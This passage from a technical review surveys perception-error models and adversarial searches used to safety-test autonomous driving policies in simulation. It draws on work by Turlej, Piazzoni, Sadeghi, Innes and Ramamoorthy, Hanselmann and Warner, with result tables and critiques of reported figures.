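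For missed markings, the model is closer to published results. *Using DP Towards A Shortest Path Problem-Related Application* (2019) tested a lane detector on 1,573 frames from KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings, and reported an average score of 97.5%, counting only the two nearest markings. A fully visible marking in Turlej's model is missing at a similar rate, a little under 2% of the time. But the detector found 99% of markings in three of the five recordings, so its failures were concentrated in the other two. The misses came mainly from over-exposure, vehicles blocking the view and sharp bends. These conditions usually last for many frames, which is another reason to doubt a model with independent dropouts.

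How long an error lasts also affects how much harm it does. *LSM* (2024) proposes a safety score for lane detection that counts a sideways error in the lane's centreline only if it persists over a minimum distance. An error that fades within half a second, or 12.5 m at 25 m/s, may be too short to count.

### Training policies with different errors

Turlej trained three driving policies by reinforcement learning to test whether the choice of error model matters. One trained with the true state, one with the simple noise model, and one with the lasting errors described above. The networks and training settings were otherwise identical. Each policy then drove 100 simulated motorway episodes with each type of perception. An episode ended with a collision or after 1,000 simulation steps (50 seconds). The table gives the share of failed episodes.

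| Trained with | Tested with the true state | Tested with simple noise | Tested with lasting errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True state | 3% | 48% | 84% |
| Simple noise | 4% | 7% | 27% |
| Lasting errors | 3% | 2% | 3% |

The policies looked almost equally safe with perfect perception, but the one trained on the true state crashed in most episodes when the tests included perception errors. It steered away violently when a ghost appeared in front of it or a real car appeared late, and most of its crashes were into the road barriers. It also followed other cars closely, which left it little room to recover.

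Training with simple noise helped a lot, but the policy still failed in 27% of the episodes with lasting errors. This suggests that tolerance of brief errors doesn't fully carry over to lasting ones. However, the comparison doesn't isolate duration, because the policy trained with lasting errors also saw far more ghosts in training. The simple noise model shows a ghost in about 6% of updates, while the model with lasting errors shows one in about a third. A cleaner experiment would keep the average number of ghosts and missed detections the same and change only how long they last.

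The 3% in the bottom right corner comes from a policy tested with the same error model it trained on. Simple noise is a fairer test, and with it this policy failed in 2% of episodes, against 7% for the policy trained with simple noise. But that difference of five episodes in a hundred could be chance.

Part of the improvement may also come from slower driving. With perfect perception, the policy trained with lasting errors averaged 26.0 m/s and the policy trained with simple noise averaged 29.1 m/s. But the policy trained on the true state was slower than the simple-noise policy, at 27.6 m/s, and was by far the least robust, so speed can't fully explain the differences.

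The failure counts don't cover every episode that ended early. In the tests with lasting errors, the policy trained on them averaged 911 steps per episode, so at least nine of its 100 episodes must have ended early, yet the thesis reports only three failures. Some of the others may have ended because of speeding, since training episodes also ended when the ego vehicle exceeded the speed limit by 10 m/s or more. However, the thesis describes the tests as ending only with a collision or at the time limit. The ranking of the policies probably still holds, because the other two averaged 804 and 292 steps per episode.

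Turlej also wrote six short tests, each with a single type of error. In the first five, the ego vehicle is driving at 20 to 30 m/s and approaches a car driving at about 10 m/s.

| Error | Set-up |
| --- | --- |
| Late detection | the car is about 30 m ahead and missing for the first 2 s |
| Constant speed error | the car is about 40 m ahead and its perceived speed is always 20 m/s too high |
| Random speed error | a new error at each step, with a standard deviation of 10 m/s |
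| Random sideways error | a new error at each step, with a standard deviation of 3.5 m |
| Random dropouts | a 10% chance at each step that the car disappears for 0.2 s |
| Missing lane markings | an empty road, with a 40% chance of removing markings for one step |

The policy trained with lasting errors had the fewest failures in all six tests, colliding in between 4% and 31% of runs. The other two policies failed in between 6% and 73%. With missing lane markings, the best policy failed in no more than 6% of runs. Several of these tests use errors without memory, so training with lasting errors helps against other kinds of error too. The policy trained with simple noise did worse in several tests than the one trained without errors, so adding noise in training doesn't always help.

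The late-detection test can't have run exactly as described. If the ego vehicle kept its speed, it would reach the invisible car within two seconds, before it could react, in roughly 70% of runs. Even the worst policy crashed in fewer than a quarter of these runs, so the real starting distance was probably longer or the real delay shorter.

### Fitting an error model to recordings

*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) used constants chosen by hand. In later work, Piazzoni and colleagues take the constants from an actual perception system. They use nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 recorded drives, each 20 seconds long, in which people have marked the true objects twice a second. They replay the sensor recordings through the perception software of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, and match each object it reports to a true object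 within 10 m.

They then divide the area around the ego vehicle into zones 10 m deep and 30° wide, and sort the objects in each zone into four groups by how much of each object is visible. A grid that reached 100 m would have 480 combinations of zone and visibility group, and the model has seven parameters for each combination.

Two of the parameters describe detection: the probability that an object detected in one frame is still detected in the next, and the probability that an undetected object becomes detected. Together they define a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on the current one. In principle, both probabilities can be estimated by counting. Suppose that in one zone the software loses a detected car in 20 out of 200 cases and finds an undetected one in 18 out of 60. The probability of losing a car is then 0.1 and the probability of finding it again is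 0.3. In the long run, the model detects cars in this zone 75% of the time, and an average gap lasts 3.3 frames, or 1.7 s.

A model with independent dropouts could have the same 75% detection rate, but its gaps would be much shorter. If the car is detected now, the probability of missing it in all of the next six frames, a gap of three seconds, is 0.1 × 0.7⁵, or 1.7%, in the Markov chain. With independent dropouts it is 0.25⁶, or 0.024%, which is about 70 times lower.

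The other five parameters describe the position error of a detected object. The model multiplies the true distance by a random factor and adds a random amount to the true angle. It draws both from a joint Gaussian distribution, which has two means, two standard deviations and a correlation. If the mean distance factor in a zone is 0.95, a car 40 m away appears at 38 m on average. This bias lasts as long as the car stays in the zone, but the model redraws the random part at every frame, without the dependence on earlier frames that it uses for missed detections.

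Many zones contain too few objects for plain counting to give reliable values. Piazzoni and colleagues therefore use a conditional autoregressive model, which assumes in advance that each parameter is close to its average across neighbouring zones. A zone without data takes that average, while plenty of data keeps the estimate close to the value counted in the zone itself.

### What the fitted models showed

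Piazzoni and colleagues fitted the model three times, using data from the front camera alone, from the lidar alone, and from camera, lidar and radar together. They then connected each version to Apollo's driving software in a simulator and ran three scenarios 500 times each. In the first, a pedestrian walks into the road in front of the ego vehicle. In the second, the ego vehicle comes up behind a car driving at 7 m/s. The third combines the two. The table shows how often the ego vehicle came within 1 m of the pedestrian or car, which the researchers treat as a collision.

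| Sensors | Pedestrian | Slow car | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Camera | 99.2% | 61.6% | 59.0% |
| Lidar | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Camera, lidar and radar | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The camera version detected the pedestrian about as often as the other two, but it nearly always failed, while the lidar version never did. A tester who looked only at detection rates would have missed this difference. The camera version failed because it reported the pedestrian's position so inaccurately that the driving software didn't recognise the coming collision.

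The camera-only vehicle was safer with the combined hazards than with the pedestrian alone, because the slow car made it drive more slowly and gave it more time to react. More traffic doesn't always make a perception error more dangerous, so a generator that looks for dangerous combinations has to choose the traffic carefully.

The other sensor setups may be unsafe too. With no failures in 500 runs, a setup's true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, which would be far too high for such ordinary situations.

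The main limitation Piazzoni and colleagues acknowledge is that someone has to define and model each type of error explicitly. Their own model only changes objects that exist, so it never produces a ghost. Under the matching rule, if the software reports a car more than 10 m from its true position, the fitting procedure counts the car as missed and ignores the misplaced report. Tests with this model would therefore not reveal that a policy brakes hard for ghosts, although ghosts caused many of the crashes in Turlej's experiments.

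### Other ways to give errors a memory

Unlike these two models, others combine lasting position errors with constants fitted to data. Piazzoni and colleagues cite earlier work that used neural networks and extended Markov models to learn how errors in an object's position and size develop over time. Much of that work used private data that other researchers can't use for comparison. *Comparing a Linear Filter with a ML-based Approach for Modeling Perception Errors* (2022) tested two ways of recreating a vehicle's faulty view from the true state. Both produced views considerably closer to the recorded one than the true state was. EMPERROR, a more recent neural network that generates a detector's errors, is part of the search method in the next section.

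Two papers use error models for mathematical analysis of the closed loop. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) considers missed detections and measurement noise. *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) covers random jumps, measurement noise and a bounded bias, a systematic error that stays within fixed limits. A bounded bias can represent an error whose size engineers can limit but whose probability they don't know, such as the error from a camera mounted at a slightly wrong angle. Because the model doesn't assign probabilities to values within the limits, a search could pick the most harmful one even if a real perception system would almost never produce it.

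## Searching for harmful perception errors while traffic stays fixed

A perception error model can produce many error patterns, nearly all of them harmless in a given traffic situation. A test generator can search for a harmful pattern instead of sampling until one causes a crash. The searches in this section keep the traffic fixed and change only the perceived state. If the policy drives safely with the true state and crashes with the altered one, the perception errors caused the crash.

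### Shrinking an error until it barely causes a crash

Sadeghi and colleagues score each simulated drive in two ways. A perception score m compares the perceived states with the true states over the whole drive, and equals 1 if they match perfectly. A rule score r falls below zero when the ego vehicle breaks a driving rule, such as the rule against collisions. The search tries to

maximise m subject to r < 0

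which means finding the most accurate perceived states with which the policy still crashes. For every other vehicle at every moment, the search can shift the perceived position, rotate the perceived heading or delete the vehicle. It can't add ghost cars, and it leaves the lane markings correct.

Sadeghi and colleagues start with a perception error large enough to cause a crash and then shrink it. Starting from perfect perception and adding small errors would work poorly because a reasonable policy tolerates small errors, so nearly every attempt would end safely and provide no information about what to try next. They adapted this approach from the Boundary Attack, a method for finding slightly altered images that an image classifier gets wrong.

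The search first identifies the influential vehicles. For each vehicle, it simulates a drive in which that vehicle is missing from the perceived state throughout. If the ego vehicle crashes, the missing vehicle counts as influential.

It then shortens the dropout by bisection, which halves the range of possible times with every simulated drive. Suppose a drive lasts 8 s and the front car is influential. The search first looks for the latest moment at which the dropout can begin:

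- Deleting the car from 4 s onwards causes a crash, so the search tries a later start.
- Deleting it from 6 s onwards doesn't, and neither does deleting it from 5 s onwards.

The search keeps the start at 4 s and uses the same method to find the earliest end that still causes a crash. The ego vehicle still crashes if the car reappears at 6 s or 5 s, but not if it reappears at 4.5 s. After six simulated drives, the search has cut the dropout from 8 seconds to one second.

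The resulting gap is short but may not be the shortest. Sadeghi and colleagues allow only three rounds for each end, so in this example the true limit for the start could be anywhere between 4 s and 5 s. Fixing the start first can also exclude a shorter gap that begins slightly earlier.

Random refinement then replaces parts of the dropout with smaller errors. Each of 40 steps generates 100 candidate patterns. A candidate puts the missing car back for a random stretch of time, up to 5 m from its true position and slightly rotated. The program scores all 100 candidates against the true states from the last accepted drive, without a new simulation. It then randomly picks one of the candidates with a better score, simulates it, and keeps it only if the ego vehicle still breaks the rule. The 4,000 candidates therefore require at most 40 simulated drives.

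To save more time, Sadeghi and colleagues simulate the other vehicles once, with perfect perception, and replay their movements in every later drive. They call this open-loop simulation, although only the other vehicles don't react; the ego vehicle's decisions still change where it goes and what it perceives next. They saw very little difference from a full simulation, which they attribute to the limited interaction between vehicles in their scenarios.

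### The nuScenes detection score

For m, Sadeghi and colleagues use the nuScenes detection score (NDS), which Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019) defined in *nuScenes*, the paper that introduced the dataset:

NDS = (1/10) × [5 × mAP + Σ (1 − min(1, e))]

Half of the score comes from mAP, the mean average precision. Precision is the share of reported objects that are real, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector reports. As the detector includes lower-confidence detections, recall rises and precision usually falls. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, leaving out the parts where either is below 10%. A reported object counts as real if its centre lies within a set distance of a real object's centre. mAP averages the results over four such distances (0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m) and all object classes. Caesar and colleagues chose distance instead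 of overlap because a small position error can leave a pedestrian's reported box with no overlap with the true one.

The other half comes from five average errors e, which cover position in metres, size, heading in radians, velocity in metres per second, and attributes such as whether a pedestrian is sitting or standing. Each error adds one point inside the brackets if it is zero and nothing if it is 1 or more. Missed objects do not lower this half of the score, because the errors cover only the objects the detector found.

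A perceived state can therefore score well even when many detections are missing. In one of Sadeghi and colleagues' scenarios, the initial dropout removed 172 of 465 detections. The remaining 293 were perfect, so recall was 63% and average precision about 0.59. All five errors were zero, so the score was 0.5 × 0.59 + 0.5, or about 0.79. This is about a fifth below a perfect score, although a vehicle was missing for more than a third of the time.

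NDS also ignores whether the missed detections come one after another. Caesar and colleagues recognised this problem in tracking and proposed a separate measure, the longest gap in an object's track, because several short interruptions may be more acceptable than losing an object for several seconds. Sadeghi and colleagues build a similar idea into a variant of the score:

NDS-t = (NDS + 1 − longest gap) / 2

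where the longest gap is a fraction of the track's length. A one-second gap in a ten-second track costs 0.05 here, in addition to its effect on NDS.

Some published NDS-t values don't fit this formula. A single unbroken dropout of 172 detections out of 465 should give at most 0.71, but the paper reports 0.85. The values for the initial dropout are also too high in two other scenarios. The researchers may have measured the gap differently, so the NDS values are safer to interpret.

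### Crashes in five scenarios

Sadeghi and colleagues tested two driving policies in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. One follows a given path and sets its speed with the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula based mainly on the ego vehicle's speed and its gap to the car in front. The other plans its path by solving an optimisation problem. Neither policy is learned. The search needs only a policy's decisions, so it would also work on a neural network, but we can't tell from these results how well one would perform.

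Before the search, the researchers fitted a perception error model to BEVFusion, a detector that combines camera and lidar data. They adjusted the driving system until 100 random error patterns from the model caused no collisions in any scenario. This suggests that the system copes with typical errors, although a hundred safe drives are compatible with a crash rate of up to about 3%.

The search still found crashes in all five scenarios. The table gives the score of the perceived states in each crash, with the number of missed detections in brackets.

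| Scenario | Policy | Initial dropout, NDS | Refined for NDS, NDS | Refined for NDS-t, NDS-t |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Following a car at constant speed | IDM | 0.79 (172 of 465) | 0.81 (148 of 475) | 0.88 (63 of 473) |
| Following a car that overtakes a stationary one | IDM | 0.94 (69 of 682) | 0.94 (67 of 682) | 0.98 (35 of 709) |
| Overtaking a stationary car with oncoming traffic | Optimisation | 0.89 (63 of 341) | 0.96 (22 of 728) | 0.97 (2 of 341) |
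| Right turn at a T-junction | Optimisation | 0.95 (70 of 817) | 0.97 (27 of 627) | 0.98 (6 of 813) |
| Left turn at a T-junction | Optimisation | 0.93 (48 of 378) | 0.98 (1 of 390) | 0.97 (1 of 384) |

Most of these scores are higher than 99% of the scores that BEVFusion achieved on nuScenes recordings. The comparison may slightly favor the error patterns, because the search doesn't alter size or velocity. The patterns therefore get perfect scores for both, while a real detector gets both slightly wrong.

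In the left turn, the most striking case, the ego vehicle crashed after a single missed detection and an average position error of 6 cm. But that average covers the whole drive, and the search concentrated its errors at the moments when the vehicles were close together, so the errors at those moments were probably much larger than 6 cm.

The tracker fills short gaps, so briefly deleting a car has little effect. Sadeghi and colleagues noticed that the search instead shifted a car's reported position in stages, with each group of errors placing it a little further off than the last. A tracker that models movement as smooth can follow this drift away from the real car.

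The left turn also shows that the search can get stuck before it finds the best pattern. The pattern refined for NDS scored 0.99 on NDS-t, but the pattern refined for NDS-t reached only 0.97. The figures in the table are therefore lower limits, and a better search might find more accurate perceived states that still lead to a crash. The experiment can't show whether the low score for following a car at constant speed reflects a weak search or a simple task that is hard to disrupt without a long dropout.

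The researchers randomly disturbed the harmful patterns to see whether similar patterns were also harmful. They switched some detections on or off and added noise to the positions, with ten random disturbances at each strength. As the disturbances grew, the share of drives that ended in a rule violation fell quickly, while the perception scores stayed high for longer. Most patterns close to a harmful one are therefore harmless, even with a similar score. Raising the detector's NDS a little would not guarantee that these crashes go away.

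This isolation also makes it hard to say how often such a crash would happen. The patterns rank high in likelihood under the perception error model, but a pattern specified to the centimetre will practically never recur. The crash frequency depends on the total probability of all the harmful patterns, which Sadeghi and colleagues say they can't calculate.

### Estimating how often an error causes a crash

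*Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2022) estimates this total for a much simpler system. Plain sampling would simulate many drives with random errors and count the crashes. If each drive has probability μ of a crash, the relative error of the estimate after N drives is about 1/√(Nμ). For a one-in-a-million crash, reducing the relative error to 1% would take about ten billion drives.

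Importance sampling makes harmful errors more frequent in the simulation and corrects for this afterwards. At each time step, the perception error model gives the detector's actual result (detected or missed) a probability p, but the simulator draws the result from a different distribution, which gives it a probability q. The estimate is

μ̂ = (1/N) × Σ Fᵢ × Πₜ (pₜ / qₜ)

where Fᵢ is 1 if drive i ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. The product runs over all the time steps of that drive.

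Suppose a crash requires five misses in a row, and the perception error model misses the car in front 2% of the time. The true probability of a crash is 0.02⁵, or 3.2 in a billion. If the simulator misses the car half the time instead, about 3 in 100 drives will crash. Each crash gets a weight of (0.02/0.5)⁵, or about one in ten million, so the estimated probability is 0.03 × 10⁻⁷, or 3 in a billion. A hundred drives are enough to get close to the true probability.

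In a longer drive, missing the car half the time produces many misses that don't contribute to the crash, and each one makes the drive less representative. Innes and Ramamoorthy therefore train a small neural network to choose the miss rate from the distance between the cars. They run ten rounds of 100 drives. After each round, they keep the few drives that broke the rule or came closest to breaking it, and train the network to make the detection results in those drives more likely. The standard for keeping a drive rises each round until only crashes are kept. They then run 100 more drives to calculate the estimate.

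Training gives more weight to drives that are more probable under the perception error model, but the raw weights differ too much to use directly. A drive with a weight of 10⁻³⁰ would have almost no influence beside one with a weight of 10⁻¹⁰, even if only the first came close to a crash. The researchers therefore raise each weight to the power 0.1 during training, which turns these two into 0.001 and 0.1. The final estimate uses the raw weights.

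The test system is an emergency brake in CARLA. The ego vehicle follows another car at 70 km/h, 15 m behind, and the front car brakes abruptly. The ego vehicle brakes if it detects an obstacle within 10 m, and a gap below 2 m counts as a crash. The controller is hand-written, so this isn't a test of a learned policy either. The perception errors are modeled on those of YOLO-V3, a neural network that finds objects in camera images. Innes and Ramamoorthy ran YOLO-V3 on KITTI images, then trained a smaller network to predict from a vehicle's type, position, rotation and visibility whether YOLO-V3 would detect it.

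| Sampling method | Crashes | Estimated crash probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain sampling, 10,000 drives | 0 | 0 |
| Misses half the time, 100 drives | 77 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |
| Misses half the time, 1,000 drives | 748 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Trained sampler, 100 drives | 52 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

If the last estimate is right, plain sampling would need about 200 trillion drives to produce one crash. After about a thousand training drives, the trained sampler produced 52 crashes in its final 100 drives. The sampler learned to leave the detector almost untouched at safe distances and to lower the detection rate as the gap closed.

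The middle rows illustrate that a large number of crashes doesn't show that an importance sampling estimate is good. Missing the car half the time caused more crashes than the trained sampler did, but the estimates are about 30 orders of magnitude lower. Nearly all of those crashes involved needless misses and had almost no weight, so the estimate depended on a few drives. Innes and Ramamoorthy had no true value to compare with, and the standard error of their estimate, 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁵, is nearly as large as the estimate itself.

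A bigger problem is that the perception error model learned from separate images, so its misses are independent from one image to the next, like the dropouts described earlier. Innes and Ramamoorthy give the example of a detector that misses a car in 1% of images, at 20 images per second. The probability of missing it for a full second is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. But if each miss had a 90% chance of continuing into the next image, the probability would be 0.01 × 0.9¹⁹, or about 1 in 740. The estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ therefore applies to a detector with independent misses, and the crash probability with a real camera could be far higher.

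Innes and Ramamoorthy also acknowledge that their model doesn't produce ghosts or account for weather, time of day or reflections from the road. They assume that its probabilities are well calibrated, which matters a great deal when a crash takes many misses in a row. If the true miss rate were twice the modelled one, a crash that needed ten misses would be about a thousand times more likely than the model predicts.

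### Imitating a whole detector

Both of these searches use error models that treat each vehicle separately and change only vehicles that exist. Camera detectors also make errors that involve the whole scene. For example, they may report the same car twice at different distances along the line of sight, or report a whole row of parked cars as facing slightly the wrong way. Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues (2025) present EMPERROR, a perception error model that can reproduce such errors, and search it for patterns that harm a learned policy.

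EMPERROR takes the true objects and a map and returns a list of objects like the one a particular detector would report. It is a transformer, a type of neural network in which the calculation for each object can draw on all the others. It has one slot for each true object, which it can mark as missed, and 128 more slots for ghosts.

A detector can make different errors in very similar scenes, so one output per scene isn't enough. EMPERROR represents the possible errors with latent variables, 32 numbers per slot with no fixed meaning. An encoder takes the true scene as input and gives each number a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A decoder then turns a set of values z into a list of objects. When every z is at its mean, the decoder returns the most likely output under the model. Other values give other errors.

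The training data consists of recorded scenes paired with the detector's detections. During training, a second encoder also receives these detections and infers the latent values that explain them. Training reduces the difference between the decoder's output and the real detections, and brings the two encoders' distributions closer together. The first encoder can then produce realistic latent values by itself when testers use the model without a detector's output. Hanselmann and colleagues chose a measure of the difference between the distributions that discourages the first encoder from making its distribution too wide, because a search could exploit an unrealistically wide one.

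The researchers trained EMPERROR to imitate three camera-based detectors on nuScenes recordings. DETR3D uses images from a single moment, while BEVFormer and StreamPETR also use earlier images. The researchers plotted precision and errors against recall for each detector and its imitation, then measured the area between the two curves. A smaller area means a better imitation. Each table cell gives the best result from any of the simpler models they tried, followed by EMPERROR's result.

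| Detector | Precision | Position error | Heading error | Velocity error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DETR3D | 0.052 / 0.038 | 0.116 / 0.053 | 0.059 / 0.060 | 0.204 / 0.133 |
| BEVFormer | 0.068 / 0.046 | 0.142 / 0.069 | 0.061 / 0.069 | 0.145 / 0.044 |
| StreamPETR | 0.066 / 0.056 | 0.122 / 0.109 | 0.088 / 0.087 | 0.089 / 0.046 |

EMPERROR imitates all three detectors better than the simpler models do on precision, position and velocity. For heading errors, a simpler model was slightly better for two of the detectors, although Hanselmann and colleagues report consistent improvements in all measures. Removing the slots for ghosts worsened the results for DETR3D, which rose to 0.051 for precision and 0.115 for position, about the same as the best simpler models.

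### Following the gradient to a collision

The policy in this test is a neural network trained by imitation learning. It uses the detected objects, a map, the ego vehicle's speed and a command such as "turn left" to plan a path for the next three seconds. Hanselmann and colleagues trained a separate version on the output of each detector, so each version had already encountered its detector's usual errors. The map is always correct, so this search, like the two before it, doesn't test misplaced lane markings.

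The search maximises

C = −d + λ × Σ log p(z)

where d is the smallest distance between the planned path and the recorded path of any other object. The first term rewards plans that pass close to something. The second, with λ = 0.1, rewards latent values that are probable in the scene. A limit also applies to every latent value:

−κσ ≤ z − μ ≤ κσ

With κ = 1, each value must stay within one standard deviation of its mean.

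Both EMPERROR and the policy are neural networks, so a computer can calculate how a small change in each latent value would affect C. The search starts with all values at their means and takes up to 100 small steps in the direction that increases C most. After each step, the search moves any value past the limit back to the limit and checks whether the planned path now leads to a collision. It makes up to five attempts per scene, each ignoring the object that the previous attempt aimed at.

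The limit is less strict than it sounds, because with κ = 3 it allows all 32 values for an object to lie three standard deviations from their means at the same time. A single value drawn at random lies more than three standard deviations from its mean only about once in 370 draws, and all 32 would practically never lie that far out together by chance. The second term of C discourages such combinations but does not rule them out.

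The table shows the percentage of scenes in which the planned path led to a collision.

| Detector | Real detector output | EMPERROR, most likely output | Search, κ = 1 | Search, κ = 2 | Search, κ = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DETR3D | 3.40% | 3.56% | 4.27% | 5.09% | 5.88% |
| BEVFormer | 3.20% | 3.36% | 4.47% | 5.27% | 6.20% |
| StreamPETR | 3.40% | 3.58% | 4.77% | 5.35% | 6.28% |

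The policy performs almost the same with EMPERROR's most likely output as with the real detector, which is further evidence that EMPERROR imitates the detector well. For BEVFormer, even at κ = 3, the search raises the collision rate only from 3.36% to 6.20%. The paper emphasises that this is an 85% increase, but it amounts to fewer than three additional scenes in a hundred.

The paper compares the search only with EMPERROR's most likely output, not with random draws from it. The search can try up to 500 error patterns per scene, and 500 random patterns might also have caused some collisions. The table therefore shows that harmful patterns exist within the limits, but not how much the gradient helps find them.

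Most of the harmful patterns affected the policy's speed more than its steering. They made the ego vehicle accelerate towards stationary traffic or brake suddenly. Hanselmann and colleagues suspect this is because driving recordings mostly show driving straight ahead.

They also checked whether the search had simply made perception worse. For DETR3D, they compared the errors in successful attacks at κ = 3 with the real detector's errors in the same recordings. The position, heading and velocity errors for cars and pedestrians were similar or smaller in the attacks, and precision was similar or better. So the policy could plan a collision even when its perception was, on average, no less accurate than the detector's normal output. This fits with Sadeghi and colleagues' result, here with a learned policy.

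However, the test is open-loop, so these collisions are hypothetical. A real vehicle would plan again a fraction of a second later with new detections and might correct the mistake. If the ego vehicle brakes suddenly, a recorded car behind it doesn't react, while a real driver might stop in time. The search also chooses errors for only one moment, so it couldn't create the half-second dropout from the braking example.

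### A commercial lorry planner

All of these tests use fairly simple driving policies. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, searched for harmful perception errors in a commercial system for self-driving lorries. Its policy generates many possible paths, chooses between them with a hierarchy of rules, and smooths the chosen path. This policy is probably closer than the IDM to what companies put on the road, though it isn't described as learned.

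In the simulated scenario, a vehicle cuts in front of the lorry, and the search adds errors to the vehicle's perceived position. The standard deviation of the errors grows with distance. It is 1.6 m along the road for a vehicle 30 m ahead, and about 0.2 m across the road for a vehicle 3.5 m to the side. With random errors of this size, a policy based on the IDM crashed in 40% of simulations, while the commercial policy had no crashes in 2,000 simulations. A crash found with the IDM may therefore be weak evidence about how a better policy would perform.

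Warner and colleagues tried two kinds of search. Adaptive stress testing trains an adversary by reinforcement learning to choose the error at each moment. It receives a penalty if the drive ends without a crash, and higher rewards for more probable errors. Diffusion-based failure sampling trains a generative model on random error sequences, generates new sequences, keeps the 30% that brought the vehicles closest together, and trains again.

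The researchers trained each method on about 1,000 simulations, then ran 300 more with each. Adaptive stress testing caused a crash in 94.6% of these runs and diffusion sampling in 3.1%. But adaptive stress testing tended to repeat one type of failure, and its error sequences were far less probable than those from diffusion sampling, which were about as probable as ordinary random errors. For a developer who wants to know what might happen on the road, the nine crashes from diffusion sampling may be more useful than the hundreds from adaptive stress testing.

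Warner and colleagues classify five of those nine crashes as planner failures and four as unavoidable, because preventing them would have required braking harder than 7 m/s². On average, though, the required braking rose above this limit only 0.23 s before impact, so the lorry might have avoided some of the four by braking earlier.

The researchers did not measure the errors of a real sensor. They treat their simulated error distribution as an upper limit and argue that a sensor whose errors stay within it should be at least as safe as the simulation. But the simulated errors are independent from moment to moment, so a camera that always places vehicles 1.5 m too far away could stay within the limit and still be more dangerous than the simulation.

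The adversary also caused a crash in all 200 additional simulations in which the cut-in happened 5 m closer or 5 m further away. Its errors are therefore not tied to one exact traffic situation, but the researchers chose these variations by hand. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) varies the traffic more widely, with random starting positions and random behaviour by the other driver, while a generative model samples observation errors for a vehicle crossing a four-way intersection. It does not search for the traffic situations in which a perception error would do the most harm.

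## Searching for traffic and perception errors at the same time

When the tests in the previous section varied the traffic, they did so by hand or at random. A joint search chooses the traffic too. It looks for movements q of the other road users and an error pattern e that together make the policy crash, and it should prefer the pairs that are most likely to occur:

maximise log P(q) + log P(e | q) subject to a crash

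P(q) is the probability of the traffic, and P(e | q) is the probability of the errors in that traffic. The errors depend on the traffic. For example, a lorry that cuts in can hide a lane marking.

Nobody knows the probabilities of particular traffic behaviors or perception errors well, so real searches replace them with penalties or limits. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey, describes the central challenge in generating dangerous traffic as exposing failures while staying within what could actually happen. A joint search has to do this for both the traffic and the errors, and it can accept less likely traffic in exchange for more likely errors, or the reverse. If a crash requires traffic that occurs in 1 of 100 drives and an independent error that occurs in 1 of 1,000, its probability is 1 in 100,000. If reckless driving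 alone causes a crash in 1 of 10,000 drives, a search for the most likely crash will return that crash, which involves no perception error.

Choosing errors without regard to the traffic wastes most of the testing effort. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (2025) points out that a perception error often doesn't change the driving. For example, missing a car in the left lane may have no effect unless the ego vehicle is about to move left, when it becomes dangerous. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) proposes inserting false, missing or misplaced objects directly into the policy's input, without a sensor model or a calibrated error distribution. This makes it easy to study an error's effects, but it doesn't provide an estimate of P(e | q).

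### A second path for every vehicle

Turlej extends his traffic generator by giving each adversarial agent a second path, the one that the policy perceives. He describes this path with a B-spline, a smooth curve whose shape depends on a small set of numbers. The particle swarm adjusts these numbers together with the steering and acceleration values. The cost function keeps all its traffic terms and gains one more, with its own weight w_se:

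C_se = Σᵢ ∫ ‖sᵢ(t) − ŝᵢ(t)‖₁ dt

Here sᵢ is the true state of agent i and ŝᵢ is its perceived state. The double bars denote the sum of the absolute differences in all the state variables. A car that appears 1 m too far left for two seconds adds 2 metre-seconds (m·s) to this term. Minimising the term should lead to small errors that still cause a crash.

In the formulas, the spline describes the perceived path itself, which is awkward because changing an agent's true motion also changes the perception error. Suppose a particle's next position makes an agent brake at 3 m/s² instead of 2 m/s² for two seconds. The agent ends up 2 m further back, but its perceived path stays where it was, so the perception error changes by 2 m. Turlej notes that the spline could describe the error instead. The perceived path would then move with the true one, and setting all the error values to zero would give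 perfect perception.

The formula also adds metres to radians and metres per second, so a heading error of half a radian (29°) counts as much as a position error of half a metre. It integrates to the end of the planned scenario, although the simulation stops at the first collision. If the program counts errors only up to the collision, as seems likely, the total is smaller for an early crash than for a late one with the same error.

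The thesis gives no value for w_se, and the result depends heavily on it. In the motorway example above, using the intended signs, an uneventful drive had a cost about 33 higher than a crash. If the difference is similar here and w_se is 1, a crash will have a lower total cost than a safe drive even if it requires 30 m·s of error, such as a car perceived 10 m from its true position for three seconds. With a weight of 30, this would hold only for crashes that require up to about 1 m·s. The problem's constraints apply only to the vehicles' motion, so they don't limit the size of the errors.

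### Merging beside a misplaced car

Turlej tested the extension in his Experiment 2. The ego vehicle drives at 10 m/s in a merge lane that ends after about 60 m, so it has roughly six seconds to move left. One adversarial agent starts at the same speed in the right lane of the main road. The search could alter only its perceived position, leaving its perceived speed, heading and size correct. Turlej generated 20 scenarios and describes three of them:

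| Scenario | What the other car does | Position error | What the ego vehicle does | Approximate length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | brakes moderately near the centre of its lane | sideways, from −1.5 m to +1 m | changes lanes as early as it can and hits the car | 1.4 s |
| 2 | brakes in its lane | appears closer to the merge lane | steers sharply left into the car | 1.5 s |
| 3 | brakes, lets the ego vehicle merge, then accelerates and slowly changes lanes | sideways, about −1 m throughout | moves to the left lane and doesn't react | 4 s |

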